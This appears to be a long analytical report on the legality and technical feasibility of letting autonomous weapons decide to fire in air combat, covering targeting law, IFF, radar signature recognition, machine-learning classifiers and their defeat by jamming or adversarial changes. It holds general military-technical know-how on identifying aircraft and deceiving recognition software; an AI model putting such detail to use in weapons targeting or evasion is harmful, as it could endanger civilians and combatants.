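None of these is compulsory. A crew that could get only two of them in the time available could still fire lawfully, but a shot based on six could be unlawful if the crew ignored a seventh that contradicted them. The Manual's general rules on precautions contain no similar list for buildings or vehicles.

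Most of the listed evidence arrives as data, which a machine can process at least as fast as a pilot, and this helps the case for delegation in the air. Radio warnings are harder, because someone has to speak, wait and interpret the reply, or work out why none came. Traffic information also has to reach the aircraft. The experts recommended that air traffic services keep military commanders continuously informed of civil routes and flight plans, but a drone searching for targets with its data link silent, as Byrnes imagined, would not receive an update that an airliner had just left its route.

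### Doubt, airliners and medical aircraft

On land, the protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if they are unsure of the person's status. If they can't tell whether the enemy is using a normally civilian object, such as a house or a school, for military action, they must presume that the enemy is not.

The Manual has a similar presumption for airliners, but it only helps once somebody knows that the aircraft is an airliner. A controller looking at an unknown track doesn't yet know what the object is, so can't say what it is normally used for. Protection then depends on the duty to verify, and lawyers have not said how sure the attacker must be. A pilot can work with a phrase like "everything feasible", but somebody has to choose a threshold of certainty for a machine. Forbidding it to fire at unknown tracks would be safest for civilians, but enemy crews would soon learn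 to avoid being identified.

The Manual tightly restricts attacks on an aircraft recognised as an airliner. Even if the airliner has lost its protection, perhaps by carrying troops, attackers may fire only if they can't divert it for inspection or otherwise control it. The circumstances must also be grave enough to justify an attack, and the expected civilian harm must not be excessive. An appropriate level of command should make the decision, and the crew must receive a warning first if circumstances permit. It is hard to see how a machine choosing its own targets could meet all these conditions, so a commander who delegated engagement to one would have to bar it from attacking airliners at all.

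Declaring an airspace zone doesn't remove these duties. The experts considered zones for unrestricted attack unlawful, and an airliner keeps its protection even if it strays into an exclusion zone. A state at war may declare a no-fly zone in its own or enemy airspace and attack aircraft that enter without permission, but it must still take precautions. If Baykar's plan for autonomous interception means treating anything inside a zone as a target, it would be unlawful by this standard.

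In peacetime, Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, forbids states to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight or to endanger the people on board during an interception. States adopted the article in 1984, after a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007. It preserves states' rights under the United Nations Charter, including self-defence, and doesn't protect military or other state aircraft.

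Many medical aircraft are military aircraft, but attackers must still spare them. Under the Manual, they carry a red cross, red crescent or red crystal on their upper, lower and side surfaces, but these markings are not visible on a radar display 60 kilometres away. Over enemy-held territory and disputed parts of the front, full protection depends on the enemy's prior consent, which the operator should request with a detailed flight plan. Without consent, a medical aircraft near the front flies at its own risk, though the enemy must still respect it after identifying it. If the attacker were an autonomous weapon, the aircraft's protection would largely depend on whether someone had given the weapon the flight plan.

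### Surrender, wounds and parachutes

Nobody may attack an enemy who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, stops fighting and makes no attempt to escape. Waggling an aircraft's wings is a recognised signal of surrender, but the opposing pilot can't see it at long range. A radio call might work if it reached the right people and they believed it. An aircraft that only turns for home has not surrendered, and its crew may return to fight.

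Pilots can hardly surrender beyond visual range, whether a person or a machine decides to fire, so delegating that decision to a machine gives up very little. It gives up much more on the ground, where soldiers in Ukraine have surrendered to drones. A machine that failed to recognize raised hands as surrender would kill people whom a human operator might have spared.

The law also protects people too badly wounded to defend themselves, but how much an attacker must notice depends on the information reasonably available. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2026) compares infantry clearing a trench with the crew of a fast jet attacking it. The infantry can look and listen before firing, so they must spare wounded soldiers whom the jet's crew could not be expected to see. A pilot who fires at a distant aircraft knows even less about the condition of the people inside.

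Under Article 42 of the protocol, nobody may attack a person parachuting from an aircraft in distress, and a person who lands in enemy territory must be given a chance to surrender. Paratroopers don't have this protection. A radar-guided missile is unlikely to pursue someone under a parachute, because they move slowly and return a weak echo. The greater danger comes from people and weapons on the ground. In November 2015, after Turkish F-16s shot down a Russian Su-24 near the Syrian border, fighters on the ground killed the pilot as he descended.

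### When the attacker must finish checking

A person who selects a target can verify it before firing, but someone who delegates the selection doesn't yet know what the weapon will attack. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) divides verification into gathering information, judging its reliability, classifying the target legally, and singling out the particular person or object. Sari argues that the duty to verify applies to the specific target about to be attacked, so nobody can fully meet it when activating the weapon.

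According to Sari, the Red Cross suggests that the operator must do that before launch. If both are right, no one could lawfully use a weapon that finds its own targets. Sari instead examines how people and machines might share the work, and questions whether a person has to make every legal assessment.

An officer sending an armed autonomous patrol into a defined area of airspace could settle part of the legal classification beforehand, since enemy military aircraft are lawful targets unless they have special protection. The machine would gather and assess information and select one aircraft. This division between officer and machine is clearer than it would be for a warehouse, whose status depends on its use that day, and about as clear as for a tank. Sari discusses a duty in Article 57(2), which belongs to the rules for land, but the reasoning also applies to aircraft because the Manual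 requires attackers to verify aerial targets too.

Proportionality raises the same difficulty, because nobody can weigh the harm from an attack before knowing what the target is. This assessment may be trivial over an empty ocean, but over a city it depends on where the aircraft will be when the missile hits, which the officer who sends the patrol can't know.

Wood thinks critics of autonomous weapons misread the duty of distinction. They object that a machine can't reliably tell a civilian from a soldier. He replies that the duty falls on the people who carry out attacks and doesn't require their weapons to tell targets apart, which bombs and artillery shells can't do. A commander may use a limited weapon in some places and not others. Wood adds that in wars between regular armed forces, much of the work of distinguishing military equipment is object recognition, which machines can do.

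Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians inside. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a broom for a rifle. Wood stipulates that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate, so both attacks would pass that test. In his view, the attacker is targeting the command centre in either case and is legally obliged to choose the weapon likely to kill fewer civilians, which is the drone.

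This argument is a good answer to the view that autonomous weapons are unlawful everywhere, but it is weaker in the case of the cleaner holding the broom. The bomb kills him because he is in the building, whereas the drone selects him individually and shoots him. If Sari is right that attackers must verify the particular person or object selected, verifying the building is not enough.

Wood's reasoning is also awkward to apply to air combat. His attacker has a specific military objective, the command centre, but a box of airspace is not one. The officer would have to say that the attack is aimed at whichever enemy fighters turn up, which is plausible only if the machine recognises them reliably. Wood is optimistic about this because, he writes, military aircraft "fly far faster than civilian airliners" and carry identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment. But fighters on patrol and many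 military transports and tankers often cruise at about an airliner's speed, and IFF can confirm that an aircraft is friendly but not that it is hostile.

### Declared hostile forces and hostile intent

Once a government has declared the opposing air force hostile, a crew mainly has to establish whether an aircraft belongs to that force. Without such a declaration, the US standing rules of engagement issued in 2005 let the crew fire in self-defence against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, meaning a threat of imminent force. The crew then has to judge what the people in the other aircraft are about to do.

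In January 1989, two American F-14s met two Libyan MiG-23s over the Mediterranean. The Americans turned away several times, and the MiGs kept turning back towards them. The crews took this as a sign of hostile intent and shot down both MiGs. Libya said its aircraft were unarmed, and the United States released pictures that it said showed missiles. Everyone agreed that the aircraft were Libyan, but the two countries disputed what the pilots had intended.

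Judging intent is harder to delegate because the same track can fit several intentions. A pilot who points a fighter's nose and radar at another aircraft may be about to attack, practising, or trying to intimidate. A person might judge which from how that air force behaved over the past month and what the two governments have been saying that day. Engineers could give a machine some of this information, but they would have few real cases to train it on, and the pilot's intention in those cases often stays unknown. An opponent who learned what made the machine fire could also deliberately provoke it to do so.

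People misjudge intent too, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did. An uncrewed jet has nobody on board to protect, so a government could order it never to fire on a judgement of intent and accept the risk of losing it. That order would be harder to give if the jet were escorting a crewed aircraft.

Soldiers at a checkpoint face much the same problem when a car fails to stop. In wars against fighters without uniforms, Wood suggests that attackers often have to hold fire until someone takes part in the fighting, for instance by aiming a weapon. In long-range air combat, waiting for the equivalent act may mean waiting until the enemy has launched a missile.

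Mistakes about state aircraft can also have consequences far beyond the people on board. Melzer and Boothby explain that military aircraft fairly often enter foreign airspace without permission. This violates sovereignty, but it is not by itself an armed attack that justifies a military response. A machine that shot down an intruder merely for crossing a border could therefore put its own government in breach of the law, and the other government might claim a right of self-defence.

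A shootdown doesn't automatically lead to war. In 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian Su-24 that it said had spent 17 seconds in its airspace after repeated warnings. Russia denied that the aircraft had crossed the border and responded with economic sanctions. If a machine had made the decision to fire, Turkey would have had to explain a choice that no person made and persuade Russia that the same software on its other aircraft would not do it again. Mistaken shots across a land border can also start wars, but rival aircraft routinely meet in international airspace during peacetime, so they have more opportunities for this kind of mistake. The legal case for delegating the decision to fire in the air is therefore considerably weaker in a crisis than in a declared war.

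### Rules for particular targets and settings

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 has no separate category for air combat. The version dated 25 January 2023, which Sari (2026) uses, defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A pilot who assigned a drone a particular enemy formation would arguably stay within that definition, but a pilot who assigned it any fighter in a given area of airspace would not.

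Autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some weapons that attack equipment under an operator's supervision. These include local defences, such as Phalanx, that protect staffed bases, ships or vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous to handle otherwise. Another exemption covers the supervised defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles, so it might include a drone shooting at a missile coming towards it. A drone sent to hunt enemy fighters would need senior approval, as would one sent to hunt tanks.

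The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants binding limits on autonomous weapons. ICRC (2022) proposed restricting the types of target, for example to military objectives by nature, and limiting how long, over how wide an area and on what scale a force may use the weapons. It also proposed using them only where there are no civilians and ensuring that people can supervise them and intervene. Both air combat over an empty ocean and a tank battle in an empty desert could meet these conditions.

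The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains the restriction on targets with the example of a civilian bus. An army may use the bus to carry soldiers, then return it to civilian service before the strike arrives. A tank or a warship is much less likely to change status. The same reasoning applies to fighters. It would also apply to a purpose-built military depot, which the HPCR Manual counts as military by nature, but not to a commercial warehouse where the enemy keeps shells.

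The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Its proposed wording covers weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents a person. A weapon that searches for the radar signature of a fighter aircraft would probably fall outside this ban, even though it would likely kill the pilot.

Earlier drafts in the United Nations talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons included the restriction to military objectives by nature, but later drafts had dropped it by the time of the ICRC's August 2026 paper. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, and at the Review Conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, they failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including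 the United States and Russia. The US preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons.

Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, is less positive about the result than the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference and the Swiss government, which called it a "significant step forward". Government experts will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and only then will states decide whether it should be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. That majority was not enough under the consensus rule, and a binding protocol is unlikely to take effect before 2029.

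## How aircraft are identified when they answer and when they do not

Some of the evidence in the HPCR Manual's list depends on cooperation: the crew answers a radio call, equipment on board replies to a coded question, or the aircraft flies where its operator said it would. Sensors collect the rest without the crew's help. The case for delegating the decision to fire depends partly on how often all this evidence fails to identify an aircraft.

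### Questions, replies and flight plans

In IFF, an interrogator, a transmitter that usually works alongside the radar, sends a coded radio question at 1,030 megahertz towards a track. If the aircraft is friendly, its transponder decodes the question using that day's secret key and sends back a coded reply at 1,090 megahertz. The interrogator checks the code and uses the reply's direction and delay to match it to a track, which the display then marks as a friend. In Mode 5, the newest NATO version, the codes change so quickly that an enemy gains little by recording a reply and playing it back. The exchange takes a fraction of a second, and the other crew doesn't have to do anything.

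Civil transponders use the same frequencies without encryption. An airliner's transponder reports its height and a four-digit code assigned by air traffic control. Most airliners also broadcast their identity and position unprompted about twice a second. But military aircraft carry civil transponders too, for flying through ordinary airspace, so a civil reply doesn't prove that an aircraft is civil. Anyone with a suitable transmitter could also imitate a civil reply.

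Before departure, an airline files a flight plan giving the route, height and times, and controllers match the plan to radar tracks. A track that leaves a civil airport on schedule and follows an airway is almost certainly the flight on the plan. The match becomes less certain if the flight leaves late, goes around a thunderstorm or diverts. Small private aircraft often fly without a plan, and air forces don't always receive the plans that are filed.

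Commanders set up safe corridors for their own aircraft, and air defenders treat a returning aircraft as friendly if it keeps to an agreed route, height and time. A crew with battle damage or little fuel may be unable to do this. Many military aircraft also report their own position and identity over a data link such as NATO's Link 16, so that every fighter on the network sees them labelled as friends. If a navigation error puts the reported position some way from the radar echo, the display may show one aircraft as two, a friend and an unknown.

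Ground forces have no equally good way to recognise civilians. Some armies fit trackers to their own vehicles, but civilian cars don't broadcast their owners' identities, and drivers don't file travel plans. In the air, a force can rule out most airliners and most of its own aircraft before it examines the rest. This helps the case for delegation in air combat, and it still applies near a busy air route, where the argument that the sky is mostly empty does not. Programmers could forbid a weapon to fire at any track with a valid military reply or a working civil transponder. An enemy bomber might then imitate an airliner's signal, which would be unlawful but not very difficult.

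### Why silence doesn't prove hostility

Researchers at CSBA, a Washington defence think tank, point out that an enemy aircraft won't give the right IFF reply, but neither will a friendly one with a faulty transponder, battle damage or the wrong code key. In a hard turn, the aircraft's body can also block the antenna.

Some friendly aircraft carry equipment that can't decode the interrogation signal. CSBA notes that NATO and the Warsaw Pact developed incompatible systems during the Cold War and sold them abroad along with their aircraft. A country that flies both American and Soviet designs, as Ukraine now does, has to fit matching equipment or operate without it.

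Crews also switch their transponders off because a reply can help the enemy. In 1967 Israel recovered Soviet transponders from MiGs it had shot down, and the US Air Force used them to develop a device called Combat Tree. It could pick up the MiGs' replies to their own ground radars, or trigger a reply by sending the signal itself. According to CSBA, an F-4 fighter with Combat Tree could identify a MiG at up to 60 nautical miles (about 110 kilometres), three times the range at which its own radar could detect one. Encryption has made replies much harder to exploit in this way, but any transmission can still reveal an aircraft's position. Military aircraft also routinely fly without a civil transponder signal in international airspace in peacetime.

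Jamming can drown out an identification request or the aircraft's reply. False satellite navigation signals can also make an airliner report the wrong position, even when its equipment is working. A controller may then see a radar track with no transponder signal at the airliner's actual position, and a transponder signal with no radar track at the reported one.

How likely a silent aircraft is to be an enemy depends on who else is flying. Over North Vietnam, a few MiGs might be airborne among hundreds of American aircraft, so one that gave no reply was quite likely to be an American aircraft with a fault. Silence is better evidence of an enemy when a small force is defending against a large attack. Letting a machine fire at silent aircraft could therefore be reasonable one day and reckless the next, even with the same equipment.

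### What sensors can measure

Non-cooperative identification compares sensor measurements with a library of known aircraft to find the closest match. It can be no more accurate than the library, and each method has its own weaknesses.

Jet engine modulation uses the radar echo from an engine's spinning blades. The blades change the echo at a frequency equal to their number multiplied by the rotation rate. A fan with 30 blades turning 150 times a second would produce signals 4,500 hertz above and below the airframe's echo, with weaker ones at multiples of that offset. The rotation rate changes with the throttle, so one frequency doesn't reveal the number of blades. Software can instead compare the frequencies from two sets of blades on the same shaft, because their ratio stays constant.

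The radar needs a view of the engine face, usually from near the nose, or of the turbine from behind. It has little to measure from the side, and designers of stealthy aircraft hide the engine behind a curved intake. A correct reading identifies only the engine, and some F-15s and F-16s use the same one.

A high-resolution range profile shows how strongly different parts of an aircraft reflect the radar, arranged by their distance from it. The nose, intakes, wing roots and tail produce peaks, and the software compares the pattern with its library. The smallest separation the radar can distinguish is c/2B, where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth, the range of frequencies in the pulse. The 2 accounts for the pulse travelling out and back. A bandwidth of 500 megahertz gives 0.3 metres, so a 15-metre fighter seen from the front covers about 50 steps of the profile.

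The pattern changes a great deal with the viewing angle. López-Rodríguez, Escot-Bocanegra and colleagues (2014), in *Non-Cooperative Target Recognition by Means of Singular Value Decomposition*, explain that reflections from two parts of the aircraft at the same distance can reinforce each other, then cancel out after a slight movement. A larger turn shifts the peaks along the profile. Missiles and pods under the wings also change the profile, so the library needs profiles of each aircraft type from many angles and with different loads. Hostile countries will not provide their aircraft for measurement, so engineers fill the gaps with computer simulations, which produce cleaner echoes than real aircraft do.

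López-Rodríguez and colleagues compared radar measurements of five types of airliner with simulated profiles of the same five, and called the results "quite promising". The test was relatively easy because every aircraft measured was in the library of simulated profiles. They point out that the software would misclassify an aircraft that was not in the library. *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness* (2026) found that software did better when it had an estimate of the viewing angle, though its data came mainly from ships. A fighter can estimate this angle from the target's course, but less reliably when the target is turning hard.

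Radar imaging adds a second dimension by measuring how far apart an aircraft's parts are across the line of sight. As the aircraft turns relative to the radar, its parts approach or recede at slightly different speeds, and software calculates the distances from those differences. With a wavelength of 3 centimetres, the aircraft must turn through about three degrees for the image to show details of 0.3 metres. A target 60 kilometres away, flying steadily across the radar's view at 250 metres per second, takes about 13 seconds to turn that far. Imaging works worst on an attacking fighter, because an aircraft coming straight at the radar hardly turns relative to it, and one that is manoeuvring violently produces a blurred image.

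A receiver can also pick up the other aircraft's radio emissions and compare their frequency, pulse length and timing with a library of radars. The aircraft carrying the receiver does not need to transmit. This method does not work if the other crew has switched off its radar. Several types of aircraft may carry the same radar, and modern radars can change their signals, including to patterns that an air force has saved for wartime.

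Infrared search equipment detects heat from an aircraft's engines and skin. It gives an accurate direction but does not measure distance directly, and cloud can block it. At long range the target is only a point of heat, which could come from many kinds of aircraft. In clear air, a telescope can be more useful for identification. Later F-4Es carried TISEO, a television camera with a telescope, which according to CSBA let crews identify large aircraft at 50 to 80 nautical miles and fighters at 10 or more.

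Identification by point of origin means tracing an aircraft's track back to where it took off. An aircraft that left an enemy fighter base 20 minutes ago is probably an enemy fighter. This method requires unbroken radar coverage, and if two aircraft cross or one drops behind a mountain, the software may assign the track to the wrong aircraft. Civil and military aircraft also share many airfields, and returning friendly bombers come from the enemy's direction too.

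### The same aircraft on both sides

Correctly identifying an aircraft's type doesn't reveal its nationality. Russia and Ukraine both fly the Su-27 and the MiG-29. Iraq and France both flew the Mirage F1 in the 1991 Gulf War, on opposing sides. A weapon programmed to attack all Su-27s would need separate evidence of which air force each one belonged to, such as where it took off.

Knowing an aircraft's type doesn't always tell you whether it is military or civil. The Wedgetail radar aircraft and the US Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft are both modified Boeing 737s. Air forces also fly ordinary airliners as transports, and these may look the same on radar as commercial flights.

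Armies have the same problem. Russia and Ukraine both use T-72 tanks, so soldiers on each side paint large letters or crosses on theirs to tell them apart. These marks are visible to a camera but not to a long-range radar, so military targets may be easier to identify on the ground in this respect.

### Clearance to fire in Vietnam and in 1991

Designers expected the first long-range radar-guided missiles to be used against formations of Soviet bombers approaching along predictable routes. In Vietnam, American crews instead met small numbers of fighters mixed with their own aircraft, and at some times and places their rules of engagement required them to see a target before firing. CSBA adds that crews were reluctant to fire at long range in any case, because they didn't trust IFF.

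The visual rule put US fighters at a disadvantage. General William Momyer, who commanded the Seventh Air Force from 1966 to 1968, complained in remarks quoted in *Against the MiGs in Vietnam* that the US had given up its advantage of detecting a MiG 30 to 35 miles away. An Air Force report from the period found that by the time fighters had identified the target, they were sometimes too close to launch their missiles properly. They then had to fight at short range, where missiles were harder to aim.

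Higby (2005), in *Promise and Reality*, a paper for the US Air War College, counted long-range shots and kills with radar-guided missiles:

| Force and war | BVR shots | BVR kills |
|---|---|---|
| US, Vietnam, 1965–68 | 33 | 0 |
| US, Vietnam, 1971–73 | 28 | 2 |
| Israel, Yom Kippur War, 1973 | 4 | 1 |
| Israel, Bekaa Valley, 1982 | 5 | 1 |
| US, Gulf War, 1991 | unknown | 5 certain, up to 16 |

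The paper gives a total of 61 shots before 1991, but the rows add up to 70. The poor results mostly reflect problems with the missiles, which often malfunctioned or lost their targets. The number of shots is better evidence about identification. American crews in Vietnam fired 597 radar-guided missiles, but only about a tenth of them beyond visual range. Both beyond-visual-range kills came in the later period, when some F-4s had Combat Tree, and Higby mentions a slight possibility that one of the two aircraft shot down was American.

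Higby left out the Iran–Iraq War for lack of reliable data. CSBA credits Iranian F-14 crews with 62 kills in that war with the long-range Phoenix missile, but warns that some of the accounts are unlikely. Long-range kills may therefore have been much more common before 1991 than the table shows.

American forces shot down or otherwise accounted for 41 Iraqi aircraft in the 1991 war. According to the official survey that Higby used, crews had visually identified 24 of them, and another crashed before anyone identified it. The other 16 may have been long-range kills, but the survey doesn't make clear whether the long-range shots hit or whether crews brought the aircraft down with later shots from closer in. Five of the 16 were certainly long-range kills, at distances of roughly 16 to 30 kilometres, two of them at night.

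By then crews had better ways of identifying aircraft. AWACS radar aircraft monitored the airspace continuously, and F-15Cs could compare radar echoes, including those from engine blades, with a library of radar signatures. Together, these gave commanders enough confidence to let F-15C crews fire beyond visual range, though commanders still required positive confirmation that the target was hostile and that no friendly aircraft were in the area. Higby thinks F-16 crews, whose aircraft could not read radar signatures, would have been very unlikely to get such permission in later operations.

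In principle, a machine could apply the 1991 rule. It would fire only if the controllers had labelled the track hostile, its own radar reading matched, and no friendly aircraft was nearby. But people on the AWACS would still do much of the identification. If the machine lost contact with them, it would have only the radar signature, and in 1991 a signature alone could not have distinguished an Iraqi Mirage from a French one. The coalition also had far more control of the sky than an air force could expect against an equal opponent.

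### Recognition by machine learning

Machine learning could improve the matching of signatures to aircraft. Much of the published research comes from China, including the military's National University of Defense Technology, and most of it uses range profiles. The data sets are small. The real measurements in *Teaching large language models to see in radar* (2025), for instance, cover three types of aircraft, none of them a fighter. The simulated data cover 12 types, including the F-15 and F/A-18, but only across 60 degrees of horizontal viewing angle.

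In *Physics-Guided Dual-Branch Fusion Model for High-Resolution Range Profile Target Recognition*, Xia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested their software on real range profiles of ten airliner types, and it identified 93.6 percent of them correctly. When they added noise as strong as the signal, accuracy fell to 51.6 percent, compared with about 20 percent for a simpler version without their model of the peaks. The software took 3 milliseconds per profile, so speed was not the problem.

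The hardest pair to tell apart was two versions of the Airbus A330. The software mistook 16.5 percent of the profiles from one version for the other, compared with 31.2 percent for an older method. Confusing two passenger versions is harmless, but air forces also fly a tanker based on the A330. All the airliners had followed the same route, so the test profiles were recorded from nearly the same angles as the training profiles. A fighter would not have this advantage against an enemy who could approach from any direction.

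Most of these programs choose among the types they already know, so they give an unfamiliar aircraft the nearest label. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JointHRRP-Net*, tested a way to recognise unfamiliar aircraft. They used simulated profiles of 12 aircraft types, mixed with jamming, but left three types out of the training. Given one profile from an unfamiliar type and one from a familiar type, the software would rate the unfamiliar one as more unusual about 90.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

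This result is promising, but the score doesn't show what proportion of unfamiliar aircraft the software would accept as familiar in use, which depends on how strict the operator makes it. The test used a lenient setting that accepted 99.75 percent of the profiles from familiar types. A weapon would need a stricter setting, and would then fail to recognise more of the real enemy aircraft. The unfamiliar types also came from the same kind of simulation as the training data, so they differed from it in fewer ways than a new enemy aircraft would.

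When all 12 types were in the training data, Zhao and colleagues reached about 94 percent accuracy under a mixture of jamming and noise. In the worst conditions they tried, with noise and jamming each ten times as strong as the echo, accuracy was about 76 percent, which is impressive for such a poor signal but hardly enough by itself to justify firing a missile.

A jammer can also deceive a radar by copying pieces of its pulse and sending them back, which adds false peaks to the profile. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming*, trained software on 15 settings, 14 of them with this kind of jamming, and tested it on six others. The software was right about 97 percent of the time on the familiar settings. On the new ones, it was right 84 percent of the time with simulated aircraft and 89 percent with real measurements, while rival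 programs scored between 65 and 82 percent. The new settings changed only the timing of a known technique, so a different technique might reduce accuracy further.

All the simulated aircraft in that study were military and all the measured ones were airliners. The software never had to tell an airliner from a bomber, the distinction that matters most before firing. Its accuracy is therefore not the probability that a shot would be lawful. Adding software to detect the jamming may not solve the problem. In simulations, Xing, Dai and colleagues found that small, carefully designed changes to a jamming signal can fool networks trained to recognise jamming (*Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, 2026).

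### The case against relying on autonomy

The fullest public criticism of the US Air Force's plans comes from four of its own officers. *Ready, Fire, Aim* (Browne, Harp and colleagues, 2025) argued that the service was committing itself to autonomous combat aircraft before anyone had shown that they could work. One of the four, Michael Byrnes, had been far more optimistic in *Nightfall*. The 2025 article identifies three problems that make one another worse: perception, data and vulnerability to deception.

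Displays in real air combat sometimes show friends as enemies, enemies as friends, aircraft that don't exist and empty space where there is an aircraft. The officers therefore reject the idea that an aircraft's software will receive a clear picture and only have to choose the best tactic. Pilots piece together what is happening from conflicting sources. A good pilot notices when the picture makes no sense, looks for more information and acts to reduce the risk. Adding more aircraft with more sensors would not give any of the aircraft this understanding.

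The officers argue that the best-known demonstrations avoided the problem of identifying aircraft. In the AlphaDogfight trials of 2020, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, software beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator, but it had its opponent's exact position at all times. In the later flights of the X-62A, the opposing aircraft continuously transmitted good data about itself. The Air Force also exaggerated how much of a flight the software controlled, and corrected its press release after the officers asked about it.

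Trimble makes the same criticism of AlphaDogfight in *Does Software Now Allow Fighters To Operate Autonomously?* He considers a fight beyond visual range more demanding, because the pilot has to weigh sensor data against the rules of engagement, and thinks intercepting an aircraft with unclear intentions may be harder still. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* still described combat beyond visual range as the next step, although AI was routinely flying mock dogfights by then.

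There have been few air battles from which to collect data. Browne and fellow officers note that the last two documented American kills of crewed fighters were in 1999 and 2017. Many military records are secret, scattered or unlabelled. Simulations can supply more examples, but only of things their designers thought of, and an enemy will try something else. The officers cite a program for detecting breast cancer whose accuracy fell from 93 to 70 percent when researchers moved it to a different hospital. The officers think large exercises can't supply the missing data, because instructors teach pilots to handle surprises rather than trying to show them every possible one.

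The drop that Sun and colleagues found with new jamming settings supports this on a small scale. But the officers also write that nobody has studied how image-recognition software performs on military sensors. That claim is now too pessimistic, because the radar studies show that software can classify aircraft under some kinds of interference. They don't show that it can interpret a whole air battle, which the officers regard as a separate and larger problem.

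Most of the evidence cited on deception comes from outside air combat. A few stickers made one program read a stop sign as a speed limit sign with more than 90 percent confidence. Subtle changes to radar images made other programs misclassify military vehicles, such as tanks, up to 64 percent of the time, and the attackers didn't need to know how the software worked. US Marines got past an experimental surveillance system by hiding under a cardboard box, turning somersaults and pretending to be trees. Software that has been fooled often still reports high confidence, so letting it fire only when it reports high confidence would give less protection than it seems to.

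The Air Force had responded to the limits of autonomy by keeping the drones close to crewed fighters. In early 2023 its leaders wanted the drones to operate independently when the enemy was jamming communications. By late 2024 they wanted tight control by line-of-sight radio, and a drone that lost contact would normally go home. Browne and colleagues object that this removes the main reason for having autonomous aircraft. It also gives busy pilots more to supervise and the enemy a strong reason to attack the controlling fighter, since destroying it would take several drones out of the battle.

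They recommend keeping autonomous systems in development until they have performed well against all three problems in realistic conditions. Until then, they say, the Air Force should buy only as many early drones as it needs for experiments, and keep investing in data links, better controls and crewed fighters. The Air Force has since gone further and ordered two types into production.

Defenders of the programme have some good answers. Current US policy leaves the choice to fire with a person, so the early drones can be useful without being able to identify an enemy on their own. The officers' comparison with self-driving cars is also partly out of date. They wrote that Waymo had yet to deploy fully autonomous vehicles successfully, but Fortune reported in November 2026, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that the company was giving more than half a million rides a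 week. That same month, however, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure, the sort of unusual situation the officers had in mind.

Their criticism is stronger against delegated engagement, where the machine would have to identify the target itself. Even there, it weakens the claim that autonomous air-to-air engagement is defensible more than the claim that it is more defensible than autonomous engagement of ground targets. The officers think air combat is a worse place to start with autonomy than reconnaissance or transport flights, but they do not compare it with attacks on the ground. Two of their clearest examples of deception, the tanks and the Marines, involve the kinds of targets a weapon would have to recognise on land.

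## How sensor errors become wrong shots

A missing IFF reply is stronger or weaker evidence of an enemy depending on who else is flying, and Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how strong. The rule applies to both pilots and machines, but a pilot can work from a rough sense of the odds, while a machine needs somebody to supply the figures.

The rule is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 5 to 1 that a track is hostile mean five chances that it is for every one that it isn't, a probability of five in six, or 83 percent. The calculation starts from the prior odds, the number of hostile aircraft in the area compared with all the others. Each piece of evidence then multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how often hostile aircraft produce that evidence divided by how often the other aircraft do:

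odds after the evidence = prior odds × first likelihood ratio × second likelihood ratio × …

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if one sensor's mistakes don't depend on another's, and in practice they often do.

### The same sensors in a war and in a crisis

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 10 hostile aircraft and 100 others, some friendly and some civil, are flying near a front line. The prior odds that a given aircraft is hostile are 1 to 10. Hostile aircraft never answer a radio question, and 2 percent of the others fail to answer because of faults, so silence is 50 times as common among hostile aircraft. Ten hostile aircraft and two others are silent, which means that silence raises the odds that an aircraft is hostile to 5 to 1.

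A radar classifier then examines the silent tracks. It flags 95 percent of hostile aircraft as enemies, but also 5 percent of non-hostile aircraft, so its likelihood ratio is 19. The odds that a flagged silent track is hostile are 95 to 1, a probability of 99.0 percent. If the same traffic flew ten times and the force shot at every flagged silent track, it would attack 95 hostile aircraft and one non-hostile aircraft.

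In a crisis, there might be one hostile aircraft among 1,000 others. A silent track then has only a 4.8 percent chance of being hostile, because 20 of the others are silent too. The classifier raises this to about 49 percent, so a shot would be slightly more likely to hit the wrong aircraft than the right one. The sensors are as accurate as they were in the war, so a commander who knew only their test results could not tell that they were good enough for the war but far from good enough for the crisis.

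Two changes to the war case show how much the result also depends on conditions. Jamming might silence 20 percent of the other aircraft instead of 2 percent. Or the silent friendly aircraft might be the same type as the enemy's, so the classifier would flag both equally often and would not help tell them apart.

| Situation | Prior odds | After silence | After the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 1 to 10 | 5 to 1 (83%) | 95 to 1 (99.0%) |
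| Crisis | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 20 (4.8%) | 19 to 20 (49%) |
| War, with jamming | 1 to 10 | 1 to 2 (33%) | 9.5 to 1 (90%) |
| War, same type on both sides | 1 to 10 | 5 to 1 (83%) | 5 to 1 (83%) |

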